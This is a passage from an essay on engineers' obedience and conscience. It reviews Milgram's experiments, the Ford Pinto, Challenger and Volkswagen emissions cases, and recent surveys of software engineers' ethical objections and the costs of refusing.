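A less flattering explanation is that many participants couldn't face the scene that stopping would cause. Milgram himself noticed that people dreaded seeming arrogant or rude if they broke off in front of the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski cite a 2024 analysis by Künstler that sorted Milgram's versions by whether participants had to confront the experimenter to stop. On average, 55 per cent went to the end when they had to confront him, and 11 per cent when they didn't. Künstler sorted the versions decades after Milgram published the results, so hindsight may have influenced the sorting. Still, the explanation would account for why fewer participants obeyed an experimenter who had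 left the building. In an analysis reported in The Psychologist, Hollander found that 98 per cent of those who refused had made at least one explicit attempt to stop, compared with 19 per cent of those who went to the end. The first figure is nearly true by definition, but the second is more surprising because it means that about four in five of the obedient participants never plainly asked to stop, despite their groaning and sweating.

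### What the tapes show about the rules

Proponents of both theories missed other evidence in the recordings because they had concentrated on the switches. For each shock, the participant acting as teacher had to read the question, judge the answer, announce the voltage, press the switch and read out the correct answer. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy (2026) checked how well participants followed these steps in 136 complete recordings from four versions close to Milgram's standard set-up. They counted a step as an omission if the participant skipped it, and as a commission if he did it in a way that made the memory test pointless, for example by reading the next question while the learner was screaming.

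*Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments* (Petrova, 2026) reports that none of the participants who went to 450 volts followed the whole procedure. They always pressed the switch, but on average they broke the rules in 48.4 per cent of their sequences, most often by talking over the learner's protests, which guaranteed another wrong answer and another shock. Participants who later refused broke the rules in 30.6 per cent of their sequences before they quit, and several of them had followed the procedure perfectly until then.

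The supposedly obedient participants, then, were worse at following instructions. This counts against the agentic state, since a person absorbed in carrying out another's will ought to carry out all of it. It also counts against engaged followership, because anyone who cared about a study of memory would have let the learner hear the questions. The participants reliably obeyed only the instruction that the experimenter enforced. He pressed them to go on when they hesitated over a shock, often going well beyond the four scripted replies, as Nick Haslam and colleagues note, but he rarely said anything when they ruined the memory test. Staff at Wells Fargo similarly learned which of the bank's rules counted by seeing which ones their superiors checked. An engineer may work out what her company cares about from a manager who asks every day when the report will be ready but never asks whether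 anyone has looked at the rig.

Careful rule-following probably went with refusal because the five steps make sense only if the learner can take part. A teacher who asks a question and waits for the reply is repeatedly confronted with the fact that the man next door is in agony, or has stopped responding, and that nobody is learning anything. Following the procedure then gives him a reason to stop. A teacher who reads the questions over the screams avoids facing this. This explanation is an argument for doing a job conscientiously, and it supports the defenders of role morality, who say that people can tell from a role's purpose when to stop.

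Part of the difference between the two groups may come from timing, though. Both groups made few mistakes while the learner was fairly quiet and many more once he began to protest. People who refused left before the later stages, so the early stages count for more in their average. They also had fewer chances to make a mistake. Someone who makes a mistake in one sequence out of ten has about a 35 per cent chance of completing ten sequences without one, but only a 4 per cent chance of completing thirty that way. The fair comparison is between the two groups at the same voltage. If those who later refused were already following the rules better at, say, 150 volts, carefulness probably had something to do with refusing.

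Kaposi and Sumeghy think the experimenter's silence turned an orderly study into unauthorised violence, and that participants were caught in something like coercive control, in which the stated rules had collapsed but the demand for shocks continued. The tapes can't confirm this, because they record what people said and not why. A man who read over the screams may have been panicking, hurrying to finish, or trying not to hear. He may also have decided that the experiment was a sham and stopped bothering with the memory test, which would fit what so many participants told the interviewer. Kaposi also favoured this reading before the result. In a project description, *Milgram and Beyond*, Kaposi attributed the experimenter's power to his lack of engagement with the participants and not to his explicit instructions.

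### When a colleague refuses

In defending conscience, Luban relied on a version of Milgram's experiment in which the participant sat with two other teachers, both working for Milgram. Both defied the experimenter, who then urged the participant to go on alone. Only 4 of 40 participants reached 450 volts, compared with 25 of 40 in the ordinary version. This is one of the largest effects in the series, and it remains when Nick Haslam and colleagues allow for the other differences between versions. When the other teachers instead urged the participant to obey, the number reaching 450 volts rose only from 25 to 29.

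Jerry Burger, a psychologist at Santa Clara University, tested this again in a partial replication. He stopped every session after the learner's first spoken protest, at 150 volts, to spare participants the worst of the stress. *Replicating Milgram* (Burger, 2009) justifies this cutoff by noting that 79 per cent of Milgram's participants who went past that point continued to the end. In the ordinary version, 70 per cent of Burger's participants were willing to continue, compared with 82.5 per cent of Milgram's, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Other participants first watched someone who was secretly working for Burger refuse to continue. Burger had reason to expect this to matter, according to an extract from his article on Econlib (2017), because people in a strange situation look for clues about how to behave, and these participants had seen that someone could stop without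 anything bad happening. However, they obeyed about as often as the others.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Milgram's participants saw two people refuse and Burger's saw one, and a single objector is easier to dismiss as odd. Burger could also measure only whether people went past 150 volts, so he would have missed any effect of the refusal that appeared only later, when the learner was screaming. His study split 70 people between two conditions, so it could easily have missed a modest effect, though not one as large as Milgram's. Because the studies differed in all these ways at once, nobody can say which difference explains the gap.

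The evidence therefore supports a smaller claim than Luban's. Two colleagues who refuse together, in the room, probably make it much easier for a third to stop, though a single colleague's refusal may change nothing, at least straight away. If another tester at the valve company had already declined to drop a run, the engineer would know that refusing was possible, but the same knowledge did not seem to make Burger's participants more likely to stop.

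### An hour in a laboratory and years in a job

Discover's *In Repeat of Milgram's Electric Shock Experiment, People Still Pull the Lever* reports that Burger warned against leaping from the laboratory to complex social behaviour. Salaried technical work differs from the laboratory in some ways that make obedience more likely and others that make it less likely.

Some differences between the experiment and a workplace suggest that people at work would comply more than Milgram's volunteers did. His participants kept their payment whatever they did and would probably never see the experimenter again. An engineer who refuses an order risks her salary, her reference and her relationship with a manager she will have to keep working with. Milgram accepted in his 1974 book that the momentary embarrassment of disobeying the experimenter was slight compared with the bonds that form in long relationships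 with authority. Harm at work is also usually remote, and Milgram's participants were more likely to obey when they were further from the learner.

Other differences favour the engineer. Milgram thought his participants probably obeyed partly because they had only minutes to think and no one to talk to about what a psychologist was entitled to ask. She can sleep on the problem, show the data to a colleague and look up the engineering code. She may also feel some responsibility for the people her work affects. Grzyb and Dolinski tried to create this feeling by having 40 participants teach the learner the words before testing him, while another 40 only tested him. Nine of those who had taught him refused to go as far as 150 volts, compared with four of the others. The difference could be chance, although the experimenter had to prompt the first group more often to keep them going.

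The experiments are weakest as evidence about training. Milgram's first 40 participants ranged from a man who had not finished elementary school to men with doctorates, and only nine had professional jobs. Twenty-six of the 40 went to 450 volts, so people evidently don't need years of technical training to do harmful things on instruction. To find out whether training makes them more likely to, a study would have to compare engineers with people from other occupations. Supporters of the critique can still use Milgram to argue that ordinary people are easily led, but if that is the explanation, the valve engineer's degree has little to do with what she did.

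It also makes her harder to excuse. The men at the shock generator had to decide with the experimenter in the room telling them to go on, and they could not take back a shock once they had pressed the switch. Her manager made one remark and left her to write the report, and she could have put the failed run back in at any time before the report went to the customer.

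## Seeing the wrong or missing it: the Pinto, Challenger and Volkswagen

Milgram's volunteers could hear the man they believed they were hurting, but people in technical jobs usually learn about harm from a file, a chart or a test result, often before it has happened. They may take part in it without recognising it, and so have no reason to refuse. Staff involved in three well-documented cases have left accounts of what they knew. A former Ford employee wrote about the Pinto, engineers and managers testified about the space shuttle Challenger, and Volkswagen and one of its engineers made admissions to American prosecutors.

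### Gioia and the Pinto files

In 1972 Dennis Gioia, who had an engineering degree and an MBA, joined the car maker Ford. He had demonstrated against the Vietnam War and criticised the ethics of business in his MBA classes, and he told his astonished friends that he could change more from the inside. A year later he was Ford's field recall coordinator, tracking reports of faults and making the first recommendation on whether to recall cars. In *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, first published in 1992, Gioia (2013) tries to explain why he twice voted against recalling the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could burst and catch fire in a rear-end collision.

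Ford developed the Pinto in about 25 months, against an industry average of 43, and wanted it to cost no more than $2,000 and weigh no more than 2,000 pounds. Factory tooling was well under way when crash tests at 31 miles an hour showed that studs on the rear axle housing punched holes in the fuel tank and that the filler neck was likely to tear away. Ford tested 11 cars, and the tank survived in only three, all of which had been modified to protect it. One possible change would have cost $11 a car. Ford did not change the design, and it broke no law because the federal standard on fuel tanks did not take effect until 1976.

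In the best-known document in the case, an internal memo, Ford's staff estimated that an $11 fix to 12.5 million vehicles would cost $137 million. They put the benefit at $49.5 million, from preventing 180 deaths, 180 serious burns and 2,100 burned-out cars, with each life valued at $200,000. Gioia presents this as Ford's justification for not fixing the tank, but 12.5 million is several times the number of Pintos Ford ever made. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz pointed out in 1991 that Ford had prepared the figures for the federal regulator, and that they concerned fuel leaking when cars roll over. The memo is fair evidence of how Ford's staff priced safety, but weak evidence of why the recall office voted as it did.

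Gioia inherited about 100 active recall campaigns, more than half of them about safety. A colleague said they only had time to put out the big fires and "spit on the little ones". At first Gioia woke at night wondering whether he had left somebody at risk, but that soon stopped. He knew he could make a moral case for recalling most of the cars on his safety list, though doing so might earn him a reputation as a "bleeding heart". He also knew that Ford could not recall them all and stay in business.

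A few reports arrived of Pintos "lighting up" after seemingly very slow collisions. One came with detailed photographs of a burned-out car in which several people had died. It disturbed Gioia, but he filed it without marking it as special. Later he saw a burned Pinto at the depot where Ford inspected failed parts, and felt such revulsion that he put the case up for review. His colleagues wondered why he had bothered, and everyone, including Gioia, voted against a recall. Nobody in the office knew about the crash tests yet. After the results became known inside Ford, the office reviewed the case again, compared the Pinto with rival small cars and found it "merely the worst of a bad lot". They again voted against a recall, as did Gioia. He left Ford in 1975. Three years later the regulator declared the car defective, and Ford recalled the 1971 to 1976 models.

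Gioia explains that he was following a "script", a learned routine for recognising and responding to a familiar kind of situation. For example, someone who has eaten in many restaurants sits down and waits for a menu without working out why. Gioia's script for a safety problem required either a large number of reports or an obvious cause. The Pinto reports had neither, so they looked like the ordinary accidents he dealt with every day, and he passed over them. Months of suppressing his feelings about dead motorists had also made a lack of feeling part of the routine. He writes that before he joined Ford he would have argued strongly that the company had an ethical duty to recall the car, and that he teaches this now, but that while he worked there he noticed no strong ethical side to the case.

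If Gioia is right, most advice about ethics at work comes too late, because it assumes people already know when they face an ethical question. He thinks codes of ethics are almost useless for helping people notice one, since they are too general for anyone to connect with a particular routine. He recommends training exercises that follow the usual steps and then interrupt them, so that people learn to stop at that point and think.

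### How far to trust Gioia's account

Gioia published this account 17 years after leaving Ford. For several of those years he taught the case to MBA students, who questioned him about it, and he remained convinced that he had been right. He decided only later that he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road. His memory of what he noticed in 1973 may have changed along with his opinion.

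He had also spent years studying how people in organisations process information, so the error he found in his own past was of a kind he was expert in. He admits that his analysis might look self-serving and lists less flattering explanations, including that his principles were never strong, that he was afraid of losing a good job, and that the company had won him over. He prefers the explanation based on scripts but has no evidence from the time that could rule out the others.

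The theory is also good at explaining the photographs, which he filed and forgot, but poor at explaining the votes. By then he had noticed the problem, and his colleagues were discussing it aloud. Before the second vote they knew from the crash tests that the tanks burst. Gioia replies that the group still judged the case by its shared criteria, and this is surely true, but people can question criteria while they are applying them. He says himself that the first vote was a good business decision "even if people might be dying", and someone who can think that has noticed the danger and judged it acceptable.

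He owned a Pinto throughout and sold it to his sister, which does support him because it is something he did at the time, not something he later remembered thinking. He would hardly have sold it to her if he had privately thought the car was a firetrap. This suggests that whatever he knew about the Pinto had never struck him as a danger to anyone in particular.

Gioia's criteria also made some sense. An office with 100 campaigns needs some rule for choosing between them, and a rule based on frequent failures will catch most faulty brakes. But the number of reports measures how often a part fails, not how badly, so the rule is worst at catching a rare fault that burns people to death. Nobody ordered Gioia to ignore such faults. He writes, "I had trained myself to respond to prototypical cues". MacIntyre thought people share responsibility for what they learn not to ask, so he would probably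 have held Gioia partly responsible for that training.

### What the engineers saw before Challenger

Engineers spent the evening before Challenger's last launch warning against it. The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings in each joint kept the burning gas inside. Morton Thiokol made the boosters in Utah under the supervision of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA had rated the joint "Criticality 1" since December 1982, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle and that it had no back-up.

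In January 1985 a shuttle flew with its O-rings at about 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12 Celsius), the coldest yet. Afterwards engineers found jet-black grease between the inner and outer rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the inner one. That summer, after finding erosion on an outer ring in another joint, NASA imposed a formal launch constraint. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's manager for the boosters, waived it for six flights in a row.

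On 27 January 1986, the forecast for the next morning's launch was 26 degrees. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, explained the danger to NASA in a teleconference that began at 8:45 that evening. The inner O-ring had to move into place within a fraction of a second of ignition, but cold rubber is hard. He later compared the difference to shoving a brick instead of a sponge into a crack. If the inner ring sealed late, the outer one might not seal at all. Robert Lund, the vice-president in Luegenbiehl and Davis's account, recommended against launching with the O-rings any colder than 53 degrees.

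NASA's managers disliked the recommendation. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said it appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and asked whether it expected him to wait until April. Someone pointed out that gas had also got past a ring on a flight at 75 degrees. When asked to quantify his concern, Boisjoly said he couldn't, and that he knew only that the cold was "away from goodness in the current data base".

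Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes off the line and took about thirty. Boisjoly's colleague Arnold Thompson walked up the table and sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers. Boisjoly showed them photographs of the black grease. Each gave up when he saw he wasn't getting through. The senior manager, Jerry Mason, then asked Lund to put on his management hat, and the four managers present agreed to recommend the launch. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of it. When Thiokol came back on the line with its new recommendation, a Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off the next morning.

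These engineers saw everything their evidence could show them. Boisjoly noticed the danger, judged it serious and said so repeatedly to people who could stop the launch. He left the room feeling "badly defeated", but he told the commission that he would never take away management's right to hear an engineer and then decide, and that there had been no point in doing more.

The engineers did lack a comparison between flights with and without O-ring damage, which would have helped them. The argument about temperature concerned only the damaged flights, which had been both cold and warm. In a later chapter, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident added the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63 degrees or below had O-ring damage, compared with only three of the twenty at 66 degrees or above. If temperature had made no difference, the four coldest flights would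 all have been among the seven damaged ones only about once in 300 times. Unlike the valve engineer, who misleads her customer by leaving out a failure, experienced people at Thiokol and NASA misled themselves by leaving out the undamaged flights.

### Following the rules or yielding to pressure

The commission explained the decision to launch as a last-minute failure of communication. Mulloy and his manager told William Lucas, the director of Marshall, that Thiokol had raised a concern about the cold and that the teleconference had resolved it, but Lucas was outside the chain of officials who approved launches. They never told the two officials above them in that chain about the dispute, which Mulloy regarded as a matter for his own level. General Donald Kutyna, a member of the commission, told Mulloy that after a two-hour argument over whether an airliner's wing would fall off, he would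 at least have mentioned it to the pilot. The House Committee on Science and Technology held its own inquiry and put more of the blame on years of poor technical decisions.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan went furthest in this direction in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, published on the tenth anniversary of the disaster. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a safety consultancy's study of the teleconference, draws mainly on her book. In the usual picture of corporate wrongdoing, managers weigh the gains from breaking a rule against the consequences. Vaughan looked for that at NASA and concluded that people had largely followed the rules. Even waiving a requirement was a recognised procedure with its own paperwork.

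Diane Vaughan called this process the "normalisation of deviance", a group's gradual acceptance of warning signs as normal. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all. When they did, engineers calculated how much erosion the joint could withstand, found a comfortable margin and approved the next flight. Further damage then looked familiar because it was within the range they had seen before. Nobody ever decided to gamble with the crew's lives. Boisjoly had taken part in the process. His chart for the teleconference included the reasons for continuing to fly, and he testified that he had been comfortable with them as long as conditions stayed within past experience.

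The same habits explain why his warning failed. NASA expected engineers to support claims with numbers, but he had photographs and a strong opinion. In *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says* (Los Angeles Times, February 1986), NASA officials said that the engineers' data "didn't hold together". On Vaughan's reading, the officials were applying their normal standards to an argument that did not meet them.

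Critics who blame pressure from management reply that the standards that night were not normal. Lund testified that Marshall had always made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly. He realised several days later that his team had spent that evening trying to prove that the motor would fail, which they couldn't do. Boisjoly also thought the burden of proof had been reversed. Hardy saw nothing unusual in the discussion, but those who noticed a reversal worked for the company that had to provide the proof. The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer.

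The critics can also point out that people sometimes follow a rule by choosing a convenient reading. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, argued during the break that the boosters were qualified only down to 40 degrees. Mulloy answered that the figure applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55. McDonald called this asinine, because such a large mass of propellant would hardly cool even after several hours at 100 below zero. He told the NASA managers that he wouldn't want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry.

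Both sides seem to be right about different periods. Vaughan explains how a joint that kept showing damage could fly for years with hardly anyone feeling reckless. She is less convincing on the half-hour in which Thiokol's recommendation changed, since the joint itself had not changed. Mason cited tests in which O-rings still sealed with large pieces cut out of them, but those tests concerned erosion, while the engineers were worried about cold. Nobody at NASA ordered Thiokol to change its recommendation. Mason denied that the remarks from Marshall had made much difference to him, but Lund said they made him wonder what he had missed.

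Like the valve engineer, Lund had a result that suggested danger and let a superior's remark change what needed proving. Once the manager has called the rig "probably faulty", the engineer would have to show that the valve is defective before the failure counts, although a test is meant to show that the valve works.

### Software that could detect a test

Engineers at Volkswagen, unlike those at Thiokol, couldn't have been in doubt about what they were building. In its 2017 plea agreement with the US Justice Department, the company admitted that its diesel cars contained a "defeat device". American regulators tested cars on rollers, following published patterns of acceleration and braking. Software in the Volkswagens recognised these patterns and kept the car within the legal limit on nitrogen oxides, harmful exhaust gases, during the test. On the road, the software reduced the emissions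 controls, and the car sometimes emitted 35 times the limit.

Volkswagen badly wanted to sell diesel cars in America, where a stricter limit was due to take full effect for the 2007 models. By 2006 the supervisors had realised that they could not design an engine that would both meet the limit and attract enough buyers. Their engineers borrowed the idea for the software from Audi, a subsidiary. On 17 May 2006 one of them warned colleagues by email that Audi's "acoustic function" existed purely to beat the test cycle and could "absolutely not be used" in that form for the American project. The name was the kind of euphemism Bandura described, but the engineer who wrote the email evidently understood what the software was for.

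That autumn, engineers objected to the software and, with their supervisors' support, took the matter to the head of engine development. After a briefing in November, he told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught. The team was still divided a year later. The next head of the department approved the project at a contentious meeting on 5 October 2007, knowing that the cars could not pass emissions tests without the software. The first of these cars went on sale as 2009 models.

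The staff then had to repair the cheat. In 2012 parts of the exhaust system were failing in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which the hardware could not withstand for long. They explained this to two senior supervisors in separate meetings, and each told them to destroy the document they had used. The engineers' solution was to start the car in road mode and have the software also check the angle of the steering wheel, which is not turned when a car is tested on rollers. Some employees objected again, and the engineers asked the head of engine development to decide. He approved the change in April 2013. Customers received it during routine maintenance, and Volkswagen told them that it would improve their cars.

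Asking a superior to decide is normally good practice, and the defenders of role morality recommend it. Here it also let the engineers hold someone else responsible for a decision they had already pointed out was wrong. The steering-wheel check is an excellent example of Schmidt's assignable curiosity, since it was a clever solution to a problem that arose only from the cheating. But Schmidt's professional has absorbed the employer's outlook and sees nothing to object to, and some of these people had been objecting since 2006.

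In 2014 a study by West Virginia University found that two of the three diesel cars it tested gave off far more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. Volkswagen spent more than a year giving regulators false explanations. On 18 August 2015 supervisors approved a script that would continue the concealment at a meeting with regulators in California the next day. At the meeting an employee ignored the script and told the regulators that the cars treated emissions differently on the road. The company admitted to using a defeat device on 3 September. By then it had sold about 585,000 cars with the device in the United States, including some Porsches. Other employees were already destroying documents.

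### Liang and the Braunschweig four

James Liang worked in Volkswagen's diesel development department in Germany from 1983 to 2008. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*, the company assigned him to make the software work by calibrating it to recognise the American tests. He then moved to California to help launch the cars and attended some of the meetings at which colleagues lied to regulators. He admitted that he knew the "clean diesel" advertising was false and that he helped continue the deception after regulators began asking questions.

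He pleaded guilty in September 2016 to one count of conspiracy and agreed to help the investigation. On 25 August 2017 a federal judge in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months in prison and two years of supervised release, with a $200,000 fine. Prosecutors had asked for three years and a $20,000 fine, according to Roberts and Spector (2017), in *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for Role in Emissions Fraud*. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

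German courts took much longer. On 26 May 2025, after almost four years of hearings, the regional court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. Jens Hadler, who led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, received four and a half years in prison, and Hanno Jelden received two years and seven months (Bloomberg Law, *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal*, 2025). The other two received suspended sentences, one year and three months for a former member of the brand's development board and one year and ten months for a former department head (Connor, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*, 2025).

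According to dpa-AFX's *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025), the court dated each defendant's fraud from the moment they learned about the software. It put the damage at about €2.1 billion, for which the four were not equally responsible. The presiding judge, Christian Schütz, said that many people had developed the engines and that the manipulation had to be seen as a division of labour in a very hierarchical system. He added that some people with key roles were not even facing charges. The defendants thought they were scapegoats. The department head had been the first Volkswagen employee to admit the fraud to the American authorities. The verdict was not yet final, and one defendant's lawyer announced an appeal. In November 2026 Autohaus' *VW-Dieselskandal* reported a fresh start for another of the fraud trials, and the question of responsibility was still open.

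A junior engineer's place in the hierarchy may reduce his blame, but it is not evidence that he misunderstood what he was doing. An instruction not to get caught would make sense to him only if he knew that somebody would want to catch him.

The evidence about who knew is good but not neutral. Volkswagen negotiated its statement of facts with prosecutors, which defines the unnamed "supervisors" as people below the company's management board. That definition suited the company, whose former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, denies responsibility. Liang's admissions were part of a plea deal. Schütz complained that witnesses at the German trial, some of whom had taken part themselves, had deliberately given false or vague evidence. These problems leave doubt about how far up the company people knew, but very little doubt that the engineers did.

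It is less clear that the Volkswagen engineers recognised the harm. The recorded objections were about whether the software was proper, and the recorded fears were about fines and getting caught. An engineer could know he was cheating a regulator and never think about the people breathing the exhaust. Kiss, who thinks conscience fails through a lack of empathy, would expect this. Not thinking about those people does not make the conduct much more excusable, since the law existed to protect them and the engineers knew they were breaking it.

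### What the cases do for each position

Gioia's account is the best evidence for the good robot critique, but it fits Jackall and MacIntyre, who blame the job, much better than Schmidt and Chiodo, who blame the schooling. He says he finished an engineering degree and an MBA with his principles intact, then lost the habit of applying them in less than two years at Ford. The Challenger case further weakens the argument against schooling, because the engineers' technical knowledge let them see the danger.

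Defenders of conscience can cite both Boisjoly and the Volkswagen engineers who protested in 2006 as proof that years of training and salaried work had not destroyed people's judgement. These engineers judged the problem correctly, but in both companies the objection stopped when a manager decided against it. At Volkswagen, engineers went on to improve the defeat software that some of them had objected to. To protect the public, conscience has to include refusing to take part.

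For role morality, Volkswagen is an easy case, because the software was illegal and no job can oblige anyone to build it. Gioia's first vote is also defensible under role morality, because he applied lawful criteria to thin evidence and left the decision to a group. Challenger is harder, because Boisjoly did what role morality requires of a conscientious subordinate, giving his best advice through the proper channel and then accepting the decision, and seven people died. A defender can reply that it was the managers who failed in their roles. A manager's authority to settle a dispute depends on whether he tells his superiors what they need to know, and Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he would have objected had he known how strongly the engineers opposed the launch. That is a good reply, but it doesn't explain how the engineers could have known that the people above them were failing.

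The cases also differ in how well "following orders" describes them. Volkswagen's engineers had instructions from named superiors and knew what they meant. Lund was invited to think differently, and Gioia was following only an office procedure that he had internalized. Advice to disobey wrongful orders would have been useful to Volkswagen's engineers, somewhat useful to Lund, and useless to Gioia, who needed a reason to look at a file again.

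### How common each pattern is

Three famous cases can't show whether technical staff more often miss a wrong, protest and lose, or knowingly join in. Each became famous because it ended in deaths or prosecutions, and some of these patterns leave more evidence than others. A fraud that prosecutors uncover leaves emails and confessions, and an overruled protest leaves witnesses, usually including a resentful one. A missed signal leaves a file that nobody reopens unless something terrible happens, and even then the people who missed it may honestly have nothing to report. Published cases therefore probably understate how often people don't notice a wrong. They also leave out objections that worked, since a launch that managers sensibly postponed rarely becomes a case study.

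Surveys that ask engineers whether they have faced an ethical problem at work cannot correct this, because they count only the problems that engineers recognised. In 1974, Gioia would have answered that he had not faced one.

Better evidence would come from studying ordinary decisions as they looked before anyone knew how they would turn out. Researchers could collect every file that a recall office handled over several years, including those on faults that never hurt anybody, and remove anything that revealed the outcome. Engineers from other companies would then judge which files contained a warning. For each warning, the researchers would check whether anybody had recorded a doubt at the time and whether a superior had overruled it. They could do the same with NASA's flight readiness reviews for flights that landed safely. The files would not include spoken objections or anything that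 staff had destroyed, so some engineers could also keep sealed diaries of decisions that worried them.

Gioia thinks experienced people may be especially likely to overlook what others would find obvious, and an experiment could test this. Researchers could give experienced recall analysts and newly hired engineers the same hundred reports, mostly of worn brakes and faulty switches but including three slow-speed fires, and ask which deserved a closer look. If scripts explain the missed signal, the new engineers should pick out the fires more often than the analysts, and asking the analysts to consider how badly each fault could injure someone should close most of the gap. If the analysts flag the fires but vote against a recall when their manager is in the room, that would suggest they had seen the danger.

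## What refusal costs and what it achieves

Many people who see a danger at work go along with it anyway. Researchers have recently asked several hundred technical workers what stops them.

### What stops practising engineers

Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, asked software engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were supposed to work on. The 115 respondents had been coding for 17 years on average, and the researchers interviewed 21 of them. The most common worries were about military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance.

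The outcome of an engineer's concern depended largely on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer reported a fault in simulations of construction cranes, and his company investigated and found a data entry error. He also objected to software that would round off house coordinates, because the rounding would wrongly deny some owners flood insurance. He suggested flagging doubtful cases for a closer look. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to dismiss him, and he resigned. An engineer at a payday lender saw no point in raising his concern, since he would have been "asking to shut down the business".

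When asked what made it harder to act, one respondent wrote only "Money." Others mentioned children, debts and medical conditions. Engineers on American work visas may have to leave the country if they don't find another job quickly. One objector's contract prevented his dismissal, but a director told him that the aid sector was small and his career in it was pretty much over. People who did act often had something to fall back on, such as savings, parents who would take them in or, in one case, a dead father's life insurance. Both hostile and friendly managers made it harder to object. One engineer found it easier when he worked remotely and hardly knew his manager, which fits the suggestion that many of Milgram's participants obeyed to avoid a scene.

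Even successful objectors suffered. The engineer who resigned over the insurance software once threw up in the car park before work. Another spent weeks in bed with depression after his employer dismissed his concerns.

The refusals took several forms. An engineer working on hospital software told his manager to write him up or fire him, because he would not put patients at risk by rushing out an update, and the managers reconsidered whether they needed the update. Some people asked for another project. Others deliberately did bad work. One engineer, for example, built a weak tool for getting past spam filters. That may have protected some inboxes, but it isn't conscientious refusal, which has to be open.

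Widder and colleagues' respondents volunteered because they had concerns, so the study can't show how common such concerns are. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) gives a better indication, from a paid survey of 217 software workers in many countries. Of these, 57 per cent said their employer's software raised ethical issues, and 38 per cent of those who answered a further question said their employer had asked them to contribute to software they considered unethical. Among people who reported issues, 61 per cent felt that their employer valued their opinions on them. About a quarter could rarely or never intervene. When people did raise concerns with senior colleagues, 27 per cent said this rarely or never changed the product, so most saw it make a difference at least some of the time.

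Women were more likely than men to take concerns to senior colleagues, and Black respondents were more likely than white ones to say that their comments changed the product. The survey can't separate the effects of sex, race and country, because the two largest groups in the sample were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones. Women and Black respondents also remembered more discussion of ethics when they joined their companies, so these differences may reflect employers who were readier to listen rather than stronger consciences.

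Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide?*, asked 421 developers in the San Francisco Bay Area what they would do if they felt pressure to restrict people's freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could also be used for surveillance. About 74 per cent said they would build it, and 26 per cent said they would refuse or escalate the matter. Compliance is easier to defend in this example because a security feature has legitimate uses. But more than half of the respondents regretted the social effects of something they had worked on at their current company.

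In IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), Andrew Duca, who founded a tax software company, says he thinks many developers comply because they fear they couldn't find another job, and most because the pay is too good to risk. Chiodo tells his students that an employer can take away only their salary by dismissing them, but can offer them a bonus of any size. He asks them whether they would do a legal but questionable task for $1,000, $1 million or $1 billion.

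Experience doesn't remove these pressures. In *Charting the Moral Universe*, Prock, Bertini and Correll (2026) interviewed 20 data-visualisation specialists, who averaged 19 years in the field and were chosen largely for their work on ethics. One had refused to cut off a chart's vertical axis, which exaggerates differences, "because sooner or later, somebody's going to say, who did this?" Another had misgivings about a project but could no longer pull out, and advised designers to be strict from the start about whom they work with. A third said that people tend to suppress small doubts near a deadline. If such established people find it hard to refuse, a new graduate will find it harder. One interviewee said he wouldn't tell anyone to turn down work they needed to make a living.

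### The argument that someone else will do it

Wong (2025), in *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work*, describes a designer he calls Francine, whose company sold software to an organisation that was harming migrant families. When the client asked for help with the software, she and a colleague drafted a letter of objection. Senior management's answer was "basically 'do your job'". Francine kept her job and did not help the client, but the company hired an outside contractor who did.

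Her experience illustrates the replaceability argument, that refusing changes nothing because someone else will do the work. The argument is weaker than it sounds, as a numerical example shows. Suppose a project will do 100 units of harm if an engineer works on it. If she refuses, her employer has a 90 per cent chance of finding a substitute, who is 95 per cent as effective and so does 95 units of harm. Without a substitute, the project stops. The expected harm is then 0.9 × 95, or 85.5 units, so her refusal reduces the expected harm by 14.5 units. The result is sensitive to both percentages.

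| After the refusal | Chance the work goes ahead | Harm if it does | Expected harm | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The starting case | 90% | 95 | 85.5 | 14.5 |
| Substitute misses 4 of the project's 20 months | 90% | 76 | 68.4 | 31.6 |
| Few people have the skills | 50% | 80 | 40.0 | 60.0 |
| Five people refuse, each as easy to replace | 59% | 95 | 56.1 | 43.9 |
| Five people refuse, each harder to replace | 17% | 95 | 16.0 | 84.0 |
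| Substitute is less careful | 90% | 110 | 99.0 | 1.0 |

Chiodo gives reasons to think technical staff are often harder to replace than they assume. Few people have advanced mathematical training, and a new team may struggle to understand a tool if nobody from the old one will explain it. Delay can also matter, because a software vulnerability or a surveillance target may be useful only for a short time. The table assumes the project ends on a fixed date and does harm at a steady rate until then. If the project starts four months late but still runs its full course, the delay prevents none of the harm.

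Widder and colleagues describe a contractor who turned down a job. The company hired someone else, which made him think he should have taken the job and done it badly. Another contractor resigned from a project and later heard that the client had cancelled it.

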